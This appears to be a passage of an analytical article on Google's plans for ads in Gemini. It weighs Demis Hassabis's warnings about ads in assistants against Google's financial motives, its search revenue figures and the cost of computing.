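An ad-free Gemini was also useful to Google while ChatGPT was introducing ads, though there is little sign that it drew many users away from ChatGPT. Hassabis had told Kantrowitz that "actions speak louder than words", but Google gave up so little by waiting that its restraint is weak evidence of its principles.

Hassabis's opinion suited his employer, but that doesn't make it insincere. He had reasons that did not depend on Google's finances, and he conceded at Davos that ads in an assistant could work. The charge of self-interest is stronger against Google, which presented its patience as concern for users and said less about how easily it could afford to wait.

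Dergarabedian instead argues that shrinking search income and rising computing costs forced Google to sell ads in Gemini, but search income was growing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) reported that revenue from search and related services rose 12% from a year earlier, to $63.35 billion in the third quarter. Alphabet's operating income rose by 30%, so Google was not short of money. Growth in search had slowed, however, from 17% in the last quarter of 2025, and Inside IT's *Alphabet verfehlt Umsatzerwartungen* (2026) reported that AI search was still not very lucrative and that Alphabet's shares fell about 9% after the results. Investors' disappointment may have made new ad space more attractive to Google.

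Dergarabedian also writes that the plan breaks Google's public commitments on privacy. That is premature, because Google promised only to tell users if it began using their Gemini chats for ads, and it would break that promise only if it started without telling them.

The point about computing costs is more convincing. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in April that Google's cloud business would have earned more if it had been able to meet demand, so free Gemini users are taking up chips that Google could rent to paying customers. In October, Google limited free accounts to its lightest model and, as Rijo noted, gave no reason. Ads would give Google some income from those users and perhaps a reason to offer them better models again. OpenAI made a similar argument in January for putting ads in ChatGPT.

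Google's choice of ad format will be better evidence of how seriously it took Hassabis's warning than its statements so far. If it keeps ads separate from Gemini's recommendations and shows them only when users are clearly shopping, it will have followed most of his advice. If it brings AI Mode's formats that promote a product as the best answer to Gemini, the ads will be harder for users to tell from advice than the ChatGPT ads he criticized.
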